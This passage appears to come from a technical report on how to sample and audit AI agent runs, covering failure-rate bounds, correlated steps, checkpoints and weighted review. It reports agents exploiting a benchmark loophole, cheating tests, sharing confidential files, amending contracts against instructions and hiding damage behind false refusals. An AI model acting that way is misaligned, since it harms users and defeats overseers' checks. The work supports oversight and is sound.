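The same arithmetic suggests that long runs are not inherently harder to audit. Suppose every step has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a failure, and a reviewer recognises failures equally well in short and long traces. An auditor who reads 2,995 single-step tasks has a 95% chance of finding a failure, as does one who reads six complete runs of 500 steps each, or 3,000 steps in total.

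Six runs are enough because failures are common at this length. A 500-step run has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of being clean, so about 39% of such runs contain a failure. The chance that all six are clean is about 5%.

If both samples are clean, both auditors can conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.1% per step, but for the 500-step agent this still allows failures in up to 39% of runs. To show that fewer than 1% of runs fail, the auditor has to read 299 clean runs, or 149,500 steps. For single-step tasks, the same assurance takes 299 steps. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on their length, but longer runs take more time to read.

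An auditor can't avoid this work by testing the agent on short tasks and extrapolating to long ones. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, models made more mistakes on the same steps when they were part of a longer task.

### When parts of a run resemble each other

It is also optimistic to assume that steps are independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may get everything afterwards wrong. Suppose an auditor divides each run into segments of consecutive steps and marks each segment clean or faulty. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the segments of one run are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 1% of segments are faulty and ρ is 0.5, finding one faulty segment raises the chance of a fault in any other segment of that run from 1% to about 50%.

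To see how this affects an audit, let σ² be the variance of the result for one segment. The total for m independent segments has a variance of mσ². If the segments are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing the number of segments by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent segments that would carry as much information. For ten runs of 30 segments each, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 300 segments carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

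That value of ρ is an illustration, and a high one by the standards of other fields. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, although the range is very wide. Long runs make even weak correlation costly. With a ρ of only 0.01, 1,000 observations per group produce a design effect of about 11, as *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates. For ten runs, the effective sample sizes are:

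| ρ | 30 segments per run | 300 segments per run | Limit for very long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 233 | 752 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

As runs get longer, the equivalent number of independent segments approaches the number of runs divided by ρ, the correlation between segments of the same run. At ρ = 0.5, making each run ten times longer gives reviewers ten times as much to read but adds the equivalent of less than one independent segment per run.

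Runs of unequal length carry still less information. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the design effect for herds of different sizes as 1 + ((CV² + 1)m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number sampled per group and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. If ten runs average 30 segments with a CV of 1, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.5 falls from 19 to about ten.

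The effective sample size describes how precisely an auditor can estimate a failure rate. Kaur cautions that putting it into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from run to run. For the same ten runs of 30 segments, with 1% of segments faulty and ρ = 0.5, an auditor who treats the segments as independent would calculate a 95% chance of finding a fault. The chance is 18% using the effective sample size and 33% under the beta-binomial model. Under that model, only 3.9% of runs contain a faulty segment, so an auditor needs to review 75 complete runs, or 2,250 segments, to have a 95% chance of finding one.

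These problems also arise outside AI. The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for inspecting plant shipments, includes a beta-binomial method for pests that cluster.

The loss of information comes from reading many segments of the same run. An auditor who drew 300 segments at random from many thousands of runs would seldom read two from the same run, so the sample would be nearly as informative as 300 independent segments. But a reviewer may not recognise a failure without seeing the steps around it.

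Whole runs can resemble each other too. Shen and colleagues found that many coding tasks either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, so a second run of the same task may add little information. Tasks from the same software project may also be alike. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 projects. When they treated the 400 tasks as independent, they falsely found a difference between the systems in 18.8% of simulations. When they accounted for tasks sharing a project, this fell to 3.5%.

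Auditors can avoid estimating ρ by reading one randomly chosen run per task. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do this with groups of similar texts, because one random draw from each independently chosen group keeps the simple binomial bound exact. With 300 groups and no failures, their upper limit on the failure rate is 1.2% at 97.5% confidence. Checking every text in every group and applying a standard general-purpose inequality gives a limit of 7.8%.

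An auditor must at least report the unit in which failures are counted. Kaur describes a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half were. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response could therefore have been anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.1%.

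Kaur applies the same reasoning to experts who try to make a model misbehave. A hundred prompts from one expert, each building on the last, count as one trial. The steps of an agent's run build on each other in much the same way. This is a good reason to make the run the unit of an audit, unless the auditor has measured how much its parts have in common.

### Few runs and changing agents

A company can generate 299 chatbot responses in minutes, but its agent may do only 40 week-long tasks in a month. A perfect reviewer who reads all 40 runs will know exactly how many failed. Even if none did, the agent's underlying failure rate could be as high as 7.2%. If the reviewer recognizes only 70% of failures, that limit rises to 10.3%. If the 40 runs were five attempts at each of eight tasks, with ρ = 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the beta-binomial limit would be about 16% even for a perfect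 reviewer.

An auditor who cares only about past runs can read somewhat fewer of them when the pool is small, because each clean run leaves fewer unread runs that could contain a failure. In a pool of 300 runs with three failures, reading 189 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 299 for an unlimited supply of runs with the same failure rate. But if only one of the 300 runs failed, the auditor has to read 285 for the same chance of finding it.

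Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that an auditor who wants to rule out m or more failures among N items must read a number of items proportional to N/m, even if the auditor uses each result to choose what to read next. Knowing where failures usually occur can reduce the average amount of reading, but it can't guarantee that there were no failures elsewhere.

Updates to the agent cause a larger loss. Ameur and colleagues' guarantee for continuous monitoring holds for one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. At 40 runs a month, collecting 299 takes over seven months. If the developer updates the agent every month, the auditor can never get the limit below 7.2%. Combining runs from different months would help only if no update had made the agent worse, which is part of what the audit is supposed to check.

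Fixing the failures that an audit finds has the same effect. Suppose an auditor finds two failures in 299 runs and the developer corrects both. The auditor can't count the sample as 299 clean runs, because the developer has fitted the new agent to those failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require a fresh sample or a procedure for repeated testing that the auditor has set up in advance. A fresh sample of short responses is easy to collect, but a fresh sample of week-long tasks may take longer to collect than the agent stays in use.

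### Testing a proposed audit

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the zero-failure formula to a related problem. As AI does more of the research at AI companies, the people responsible for that research may stop understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of research, each of which may combine hundreds of agent runs, and question the people responsible. Those people would have to explain the work without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back any release that depends on the work until they could.

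They calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one such failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest budget. That seems reasonable for their main concern, a widespread loss of understanding.

The calculation assumes that the auditors choose work at random and that failures are independent. Failures probably cluster, because a team that has stopped reading its AI's code on one project has probably stopped on others. But this hardly matters if the auditors draw each piece at random from a long list covering the whole company, because each draw has a 25% chance of landing on a failure however the failures are spread across teams.

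Clustering matters if auditors save time by choosing a few teams and examining several pieces of work from each. Suppose they divide the 17 audits among four randomly chosen teams. If a quarter of teams fail on everything and the rest on nothing, the chance of finding a failure drops from 99% to 68%. Under a beta-binomial model with a within-team correlation of ρ = 0.5, the chance is about 90%. Clustering can help auditors who instead cover every team, since one audit would be enough to expose a team that fails on everything. Bodkin and colleagues suggest spreading some audits across organisational units. They also require auditors to go ahead with every randomly selected audit, even when a preliminary look suggests that the work is fine.

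The table also assumes that the auditors always recognise poor understanding. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, 17 audits give a 96% chance of finding a failure, and it takes 24 audits to reach 99%.

If 17 audits find no failures, auditors can be 95% confident only that people fail to understand less than about 16% of the work. Seventeen audits are also far too few to detect rare damage by agents. If 1% of runs did damage, a random sample of 17 would have about a 16% chance of including one. For lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to look for signs of risk, such as code that people have barely reviewed, rather than rely on random selection alone.

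## Which runs and which parts of a run to review

An auditor who can't read hundreds of whole runs can read parts of each run or concentrate on the runs most likely to contain a failure.

### Reading some of the steps

The simplest design is to read steps at random. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and five of them each show the failure clearly enough for a reviewer to recognise it. A random sample of 50 steps misses any given step 95% of the time and misses all five about 77% of the time (0.95^5), so it finds the failure about 23% of the time. If only one step reveals the failure, the chance drops to 5%. Random sampling works best for failures that recur and can be recognised from a single step.

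Reading 50 consecutive steps gives the reviewer more context. If the five steps are adjacent, a random block of 50 includes at least one of them only about 6% of the time, but it includes all five about 5% of the time. Fifty scattered steps would include all five about once in four million samples. A block is therefore much better when the reviewer has to follow a sequence, such as an agent misreading an error message and then acting on it.

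Both designs usually miss failures that can only be recognized by comparing distant steps. Suppose the user says at step 40 that the agent must not touch the billing table, and the agent edits it at step 700. The edit looks routine to anyone who hasn't read step 40. A random sample of 50 steps includes both steps about once in 400 attempts, and a block of 50 never does. Reviewers would do better to search the trace for earlier steps related to each one they sample. The sample includes step 700 5% of the time, and a reviewer who then searches for earlier mentions of the billing table will find the failure. This catches it about 20 times as often as reading the random sample alone.

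The missing context can also lie outside the run. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed an AI reviewer a step in which a coding agent searched a repository's history, where it could find the correct fix. The reviewer called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after it was given a report describing the loophole.

Another shortcut is to read only the start and end of a transcript. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest reading some transcripts this way and others in full, so that reviewers can cover more transcripts. This can catch a misread instruction or a false claim of success. In the Alex Turner run, the first 20 or so actions should include the renaming and the misdirected message, and the last few show the agent still waiting. But in the failed coding runs that Shen and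 colleagues studied, the chance of success fell most sharply at a median of 28% of the way through. In a 1,000-step run that would be around step 280, which someone reading only the first and last 25 steps would miss.

### Checking the state of the system

Many failures leave a change in the system the agent worked on, so an auditor can inspect that system instead of reading the agent's steps. If a failure halfway through a run leaves a change that lasts until the end, one check at a random moment has a 50% chance of finding it, and two independent checks have a 75% chance (1 − 0.5²). A check at the end always finds it if the reviewer recognises the change as wrong.

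Fixed checkpoints are better than random checks for detecting changes that may not last. If the harness saves a copy of the system every 250 steps, any change that lasts at least 250 steps will appear in at least one copy. Four checks at random moments would find a 250-step change only about 68% of the time. A change that lasts 100 steps will appear in a copy about 40% of the time, as long as its timing is unrelated to the checkpoints. If the agent happens to undo its changes just before each checkpoint, none of the copies will show them. Choosing the first checkpoint at random makes that less likely.

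An auditor can also use saved copies to find where a lasting change began. The auditor checks the middle of the run, then the middle of the half where the change began, and so on. For a run of 1,000 steps with a copy saved at each step, this takes about ten checks.

Comparing only the first and final states takes little enough work to do for every run. It misses anything the agent undid before the end, and any action that didn't change the system, such as reading a confidential file. It also misses changes to anything the auditor doesn't compare, as happened with Khurdi's checker.

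A final state can also look right even though the agent worked poorly to reach it. *AgentLens* (2026) calls this a "lucky pass" and scores coding runs on both the agent's process and the result. It compares each run with a reference map of the task and lowers the score for backtracking and blind retries. Backtracking is sometimes sensible exploration, so low scores are probably better used to choose which runs to review than to judge them.

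Checking the system can reveal changes that are missing from the trace. Financial auditors have long known about the problem of missing records. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for auditors of US public companies, warns that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. To find sales that a company never recorded, an auditor might start from its shipping documents. Similarly, if an agent starts a script that keeps changing files after logging stops, the changes will be in the system but not in the trace.

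### A few whole runs or parts of many

Researchers who want to know what kinds of failure exist often read a sample of whole runs. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents that shop online, sampled 200 runs uniformly at random. One researcher first read some of them without a predefined scheme, noting where the agent departed from the user's request. The codebook for the full sample covered questions such as whether the agent had forgotten a relevant fact by the time it committed to a product. A program extracted whatever was in the action log, such as which products the agent had visited.

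Whole runs contain the distant context that samples of steps lack, but they take so long to read that the auditor sees few of them. Suppose 10% of 1,000-step runs contain a failure and the reviewer has time for 1,000 steps. The reviewer could read one whole run or 50 steps from each of 20 runs. The chance of finding at least one failure depends on what it takes to recognise one:

| What the reviewer must see | One whole run | 50 random steps from each of 20 runs | One block of 50 from each of 20 runs |
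|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five adjacent steps | 10% | 37% | 11% |
| One particular step | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two particular steps, far apart | 10% | 0.5% | 0% |

Spreading the reading over many runs helps a lot when a failure is visible in several places in a run, makes no difference when it is visible in only one, and is nearly useless when the reviewer has to connect two distant steps. It also gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate, because parts of the same run tend to be alike. An auditor who doesn't yet know what the failures look like should probably start by reading some whole runs, then choose a design that requires less reading for the kinds of failure found.

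### Choosing by warning signs

Some steps are too important to leave to random sampling. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to cause a serious misstatement by itself. For an agent, the equivalents would be deletions, payments and outgoing messages. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. If a run contains four such actions, reading each with five steps on either side takes 44 steps, which leaves six steps of a 50-step budget for random sampling. This method finds damage that is visible around the action, but not cases where the agent should have acted and didn't.

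In their guide, Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and METR, list many signs that can help auditors choose which whole transcripts to read. Auditors can sample across lengths and scores, including runs that barely passed or failed and tasks with inconsistent results across attempts. They can also look for tool errors, runs that came close to a limit, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. A success in suspiciously few steps may mean that the agent found a shortcut. Dubois and colleagues also recommend oversampling rare but important groups, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. In their worked example, models had done unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks, and reading low-scoring runs revealed that some had refused to perform key steps. The advice is sensible, although they acknowledge that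 much current knowledge comes from informal experiments and anecdote.

A small controlled comparison supports choosing by warning signs. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, took 100 customer-service runs from τ-bench at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 with signs that a program can detect cheaply. These signs included users rephrasing their requests, agents repeating failed calls, and even users saying thank you. Three annotators, who didn't know which method had picked each run, judged whether it gave a developer a plausible idea for improving the agent:

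| Selection | Informative runs | Informative among successful runs | Failed runs in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 41% | 37% |
| Long conversations | 74% | 50% | 70% |
| Warning signs | 82% | 67% | 52% |

The annotators agreed only moderately about which runs were informative. Long conversations contained the most failures, but the warning signs were better for finding successful runs worth reading. As the last column shows, the failure rate was 37% in the random sample and nearly twice that in the long conversations, so treating a selected sample as typical can badly distort the estimate.

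*TRACER* (2026), which predicts failures from signs of uncertainty in the agent's and the user's messages, found that breakdowns came with a few sharp spikes in these signs. Averaging over the whole run dilutes the spikes, so it makes sense to rank runs by their worst step. But the longer a clean run is, the more likely it is to be flagged by chance. If a warning sign wrongly appears on one step in 1,000, independently each time, it will flag 63% of clean 1,000-step runs.

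An auditor can also look for unusual behavior without deciding in advance what counts as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, summarizes each step, groups similar steps, and highlights those that one agent takes much more often than others. It can also compare one agent's behavior on different sets of tasks. In three tests on coding benchmarks, a reviewer following its ranking would need to review about four, three and one steps to find the first confirmed misbehavior, compared with 91, 29 and six in random order. The tool also revealed a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code. Agents could copy the original code from the repository's history. After the maintainers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

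These tests were favorable to the method because the misbehavior was fairly common in one group of runs. Even in the hardest of the three tests, it made up 1.1% of the steps. An audit for rare damage can't rely on this method alone. Zhong and colleagues note that a failure in only one run may not stand out, and that the method loses much of its advantage when misbehavior is equally common in every group.

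A good filter can still miss most errors. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts clinical-trial results into tables, sent 15.6% of table entries for human review. Those entries contained only 40% of the errors, though that was much better than choosing the same number at random. The developer guide *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* from hamel.dev recommends including some random traces in every batch. It points out that a classifier tends to find problems that are already known, and that user feedback misses whatever users don't report.

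### Estimating a rate from a risk-weighted sample

Random traces also let an auditor estimate the failure rate while still concentrating on suspicious runs. Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 runs into 900 routine ones and 100 flagged ones. The auditor reads a random 2% of the routine runs (18) and finds one failure, then reads a random 50% of the flagged runs (50) and finds ten. Of the 68 runs in the audit sample, 16% failed, but most of them were flagged. To correct for this, the auditor divides each failure by its run's probability of selection:

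1/0.02 + 10/0.5 = 50 + 20 = 70

Inverse-probability weighting gives an estimate of 70 failures, or 7% of all runs. A run with a 2% chance of selection represents 50 routine runs, including itself, while a run with a 50% chance represents two. Financial auditors do the same when they project errors from a sample. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who checks every twentieth item and finds $3,000 of overstatements in total projects $60,000 for the whole set. The auditor then adds any errors from items that were all checked instead of sampled, without scaling them up.

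Correcting for oversampling can change an estimate substantially. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Only 11.5% of skills included scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of their sample to see more flaws in code. In the sample, 38.7% of skills were vulnerable. Weighting reduced the estimate to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan found across the full collection.

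In the 1,000-run example, the single failure found among the 18 sampled routine runs contributes 50 of the estimated 70 failures. If the sample had not included that failure, the estimate would have been 20, and a second routine failure would have raised it to 120. The standard error is about 50, and more than 99% of the variance comes from the 18 routine runs. At 95% confidence, one failure in those 18 runs is consistent with one to about 240 failures among the 900 routine runs.

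The weights themselves give a warning of this. If w is a run's weight, the effective sample size is roughly:

(Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/(18 × 50² + 50 × 2²) ≈ 22

The 68 runs therefore provide about as much information about the overall rate as 22 equally weighted ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content-monitoring system that displays a similar figure on its dashboards, which seems a good practice for agent audits too.

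A different division of the same 68 reviews would give a better estimate. The most efficient division, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. If the true numbers of failures were exactly 50 and 20, the designs would compare like this:

| Design | Routine runs read | Flagged runs read | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the total |
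|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly flagged runs | 18 | 50 | 11 | 48 |
| Simple random sample | about 61 | about 7 | 5 | 30 |
| Neyman allocation | 57 | 11 | 5 | 29 |

Reviewing mostly flagged runs finds twice as many failures as a simple random sample but gives a considerably worse estimate of the failure rate. Even the best split of reviews between flagged and unflagged runs barely improves on the random sample's estimate here, because most of the failures are in runs the filter didn't flag. The filter would help estimation more if unflagged runs almost never failed.

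The weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes. One false alarm among the routine runs would add 50 nonexistent failures to the estimate, so a second reviewer should check any failure with a large weight. If the failure is confirmed, reviewers shouldn't dismiss it as a fluke without strong evidence. The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, allows an auditor to treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has established with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the rest. Under that rule, a confirmed failure in a routine run would normally count as 50.

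If the auditor reads only flagged runs, no weighting can recover the overall failure rate. The routine runs have no chance of selection, so their weight, one divided by the probability of selection, is undefined. The ten failures still imply about 20 among the flagged runs, but the 900 routine runs could contain any number from zero to 900. The PCAOB therefore requires every item in the sampled population to have a chance of being selected.

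Estimating selection probabilities afterwards is a poor substitute for setting them in advance. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested this on a measure of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The rate was 50.7% across all cases but about 58% among those the model had answered correctly. Weights estimated from the number of operations in each problem closed only 23% to 34% of that gap, presumably because other factors also affected which cases were sampled. *Harness-Bench* (2026) instead plans its sample in advance, selecting 20 runs with full marks and 60 others for each combination of model and harness, and records each run's probability of selection.

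### Sampling the agent that people will use

Even a well-weighted sample can mislead if it comes from the wrong stage of the work. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies models that predict which designs, such as new materials or neural networks, will do well. A model rates many candidates and picks the one with the highest rating. If it badly overrates 1% of candidates and picks from 100, the chance that its pick is one of them can be as high as 63% (1 − 0.99^100), but checking random candidates would reveal only the 1%. The risk can also be much lower, depending on where the model's errors fall. Two models of the same type overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, but when they picked from 1,000 candidates, one never chose a badly overrated candidate and the other always did.

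Ma and Zhao's solution is to audit the whole workflow. In each round, the auditor draws a set of candidates, lets the model choose one, and checks only that choice. As with whole runs, about 300 rounds without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of choices fail. They prove that, in the worst case, no design can give the same guarantee with substantially fewer checks. The guarantee applies only to that model and that kind of candidate, so it no longer holds if the developer retrains the model or the candidates change.

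Language-model agents could have the same problem, though the study didn't involve them. Suppose a coding agent writes 20 patches and submits the one that scores best on its tests. If the agent cheats the tests in 1% of its patches, and a cheating patch always scores highest, about 18% of its submissions will be cheats. An auditor who sampled from all the patches would report 1%. It's therefore safer to audit what the agent submits when it has the harness, tools and permissions it has in ordinary use.

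A new agent has no record of ordinary use, and its predecessor may have worked in quite different situations. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose filling the gaps with a few test runs, or probes. They choose probes to minimise this sum over all combinations of situation and action:

Ψ = Σ d²/q

Here d is the share of the new agent's time in a combination, and q is the combination's share of the old logs and probes together. The sum is 1 when the shares match and becomes very large when something the new agent does often is rare in the data. A bound on the mean squared error of the estimate is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs.

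As a simplified example, suppose a new agent will spend half its time in each of two situations, but 90 of 100 old runs took place in the first. Then Ψ = 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1, or about 2.8. Adding 80 runs of the new agent, split evenly, reduces Ψ to about 1.2, while putting all 80 in the second situation reduces it to 1. In practice, a probe has to reach a situation through a possible sequence of actions, so the method includes that constraint. It also updates its plan as results come in.

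The researchers tested the method on a simple grid world, a simulated lunar lander, and a driving simulator that used logs of real traffic. The errors below are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Test | Old runs | Probes | Error with random probes | Error from running the new agent | Error with designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 100 | 5 | 8.494 | 0.744 | 0.085 |
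| Lunar lander | 1,000 | 200 | 184.79 | 55.46 | 23.75 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

The errors are mean squared errors for the first two tests, and root-mean-square errors multiplied by 100 for driving. Designed probes did best in six of the seven driving settings. In the other, shown in the last row, running the new agent did slightly better. The advantage of designed probes also shrank as the number of probes grew. With 200 probes in the same grid world, their error was 0.004, compared with 0.006 from running the new agent.

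None of these tests involved a language-model agent. The grid world has 15 positions and four actions, and the driving test grouped situations into 40 clusters. A software project has no such short list of situations, and what matters in each may depend on something the agent read hundreds of steps earlier. The method also estimates only average performance, and an agent that deletes a customer database once in 1,000 runs could still have an excellent average. Li and colleagues leave estimating the worst outcomes to future work.

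## What repeated runs of the same task show

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so repeated runs can show whether a failure comes from the task or from chance, which a sample of different tasks can't. If an agent deletes the wrong records every time it attempts a task, one run is enough to find the problem. If it does so one time in six, a clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean. In the experiments so far, failure to complete the task tends to repeat across runs, while damage more often happens by chance, although some damage occurs every time.

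### Damage that comes and goes

Khurdi's 2,128 runs come from AgentRelBench (August 2026), a test of how often damage recurs. Its 20 tasks cover customer service and IT support. Some involve customers with nearly identical names, some call for a bulk deletion that is easy to make too broad, and some include a request that the agent should refuse after reading the records. The runs cover nine models from six families. Each model usually attempted a task eight or 16 times, but attempted the approval-board task up to 32 times.

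Every run started with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, a program compared the final database with the original and counted any change that wasn't on the task's list of allowed changes as damage. No AI judge graded the runs, so differences between them can't come from an inconsistent grader.

No task caused damage on every run. The highest rate was 12 runs in 16, which two combinations of model and task reached. But at least one model from each family did damage on the approval-board task. If the observed rates are the true ones, this is how many runs of that task an auditor would need for a 95% chance of seeing damage:

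| Model | Damaging runs | Chance that one run is clean | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 | 25% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 of 32 | 63% | 7 |
| Mistral 24B | 4 of 16 | 75% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 84% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 88% | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 16 | 94% | 47 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in the test, though newer models have since overtaken it. It did damage in 5 of its 32 runs (15.6%), so an audit of a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. An audit of four runs would miss it about half the time (0.844^4), and it would take 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. With only five damaging runs, the estimated rate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is 5.3% to 32.8%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from eight to about 55.

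For each pair of model and task that produced damage in at least one run, Khurdi also calculated the chance that a single run would miss it. This chance averaged 80% over the 13 such pairs from the four models used to develop the test. For the three models kept aside, it averaged 57.5%, but over only five pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance. Giving more weight to the pairs with more damaging runs lowers the 57.5% to 49.4%. The 80% figure is also weakened because Khurdi had adjusted the tasks using some of the same models.

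Both averages probably understate how often one run misses damage, because they leave out pairs in which damage was possible but didn't happen in any run. A model that does damage on 5% of its runs of a task has only a 34% chance of doing any in eight runs. Eight runs also give a poor estimate of the damage rate for any one task. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B each did damage in three of their first eight runs of the approval-board task, but when Khurdi ran each model 16 more times, Llama did damage in 12 runs and Qwen in one. Some of that difference may be due to the companies hosting the models, since Khurdi noticed that damage rates varied by host.

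More runs help only if the reviewer can recognise the damage. A grader who trusted the agent's own account would miss the damage hidden by Llama's false refusals. Khurdi had expected such refusals to be the paper's main finding, but the criteria set in advance ruled out calling them a general problem.

### Damage that repeats every time

In AgentRelBench, Khurdi found five pairs of model and task in which the model did damage in at least one run. Each pair also had at least one clean run, which proves that none of them fails every time. This is weak evidence about other tasks, because with only five pairs, up to 45% of damaging pairs elsewhere could still fail every time, at 95% confidence.

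Another benchmark, *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), did find damage that repeated. It tested six models on 44 tasks in imitation email, calendar, document, file-storage and chat services. It ran each task five times in each of 33 combinations of model, harness and instructions, and also scored runs by comparing databases. In one task, the agent had to share some files with outside contacts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared a whole folder, including confidential contracts, on all ten runs in which it had instructions for using the services. Ten out of ten implies a true rate of at least 74%, at 95% confidence.

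In a second case, a legal document told the agent not to amend any contracts until the clients had received notice. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenClaw harness, amended contracts in five of ten runs. Five of the ten runs came without instructions for using the services, and in that condition the model took no unsafe action on any task, so it must have amended the contracts in all five of the other runs. The way the benchmark reports its results makes this pattern easy to miss. An auditor who repeats a task should keep the harness and instructions fixed, or a difference between two setups will look like chance.

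The same task also produced damage that varied from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 amended the contracts in three of 20 runs in the Claude Code harness. In one of them, it noticed the legal restriction, then dismissed it under a safety rule against following instructions hidden in documents.

### Task failure repeats more often

Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of the pairs of model and task in METR's data, the model either passed every run or failed every run. If each run had independently had the success rate that the time-horizon curve predicts for a task of that length, the figure would have been only about 60%. The difference arises mainly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

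Agreement between repeated runs is most striking near a model's time horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR found that GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every run and failed another third on every run. If each run had been a coin flip, about 3% of these tasks would have given the same result six times in a row.

Runs that start together could also have matching results because they share faults. Zhao compared pairs of METR runs started together with pairs started at different times and found no clear difference in how often both runs succeeded. The test could easily have missed a small effect, but a small effect could not explain the matching results on two thirds of GPT-5's tasks.

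The share of unanimous results is a poor way to compare task failure with damage, because damage is rare. In AgentRelBench, 55 of the 60 pairs for the held-out models were unanimous because no damage occurred. A more useful measure is the chance that a second run fails, or does damage, if the first one did. For task failure by GPT-5 near its horizon, that chance is more than 80%, assuming that it passed about half of its runs on the remaining third of tasks. For damage by the held-out models, it is about 53%, based on Khurdi's counts.

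Damage was still concentrated in certain tasks. After one damaging run, the chance of damage on the next run of the same task was about fifteen times the average rate of 3.5% over those 60 pairs. An auditor who finds damage should therefore repeat that task to learn whether the agent causes damage nearly every time or only occasionally.

ClawsBench allows a comparison within a single model. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran 40 tasks 30 times each, and the intraclass correlation of its scores was 0.48. Roughly half of the variation in scores therefore came from differences between tasks and half from differences between runs of the same task. Li and colleagues also split ten runs of each task into two groups of five and measured how well the groups agreed about which tasks went well. After a standard correction for the smaller groups, the agreement was 0.93 for task success and 0.84 for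 unsafe actions. The formula behind that correction is:

R = kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here R is the reliability of an average over k runs, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With k = 10, the two results imply a ρ of about 0.58 for task success and 0.35 for unsafe actions. Unsafe actions therefore seem to depend more on chance than task success does, although the benchmark measures success and safety on different tasks.

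Khurdi reports an intraclass correlation of only 0.21 for damage across the held-out models and two Claude models. Directly counting how often two runs of the same task both did damage gives about 0.5 for the held-out models. There are so few damaging pairs that the estimate depends too much on the method to show how much more randomly damage occurs than task failure.

### Succeeding every time

A company that gives an agent the same job every week may care more about whether it succeeds every time than about its average success rate. The all-of-k success rate, often written pass^k, is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. Princeton's *Key Findings*, from a tracker of agent reliability, report that every model solves substantially more tasks at least once than it solves on every run.

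If an agent passed a task in five of six runs, the estimate of its all-of-four rate, the chance that four runs all succeed, is the share of four-run combinations that contain only successes. Five of the 15 possible combinations do, so the estimate is one third. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 48%, which tends to be too high because the power magnifies overestimates of the success rate more than underestimates.

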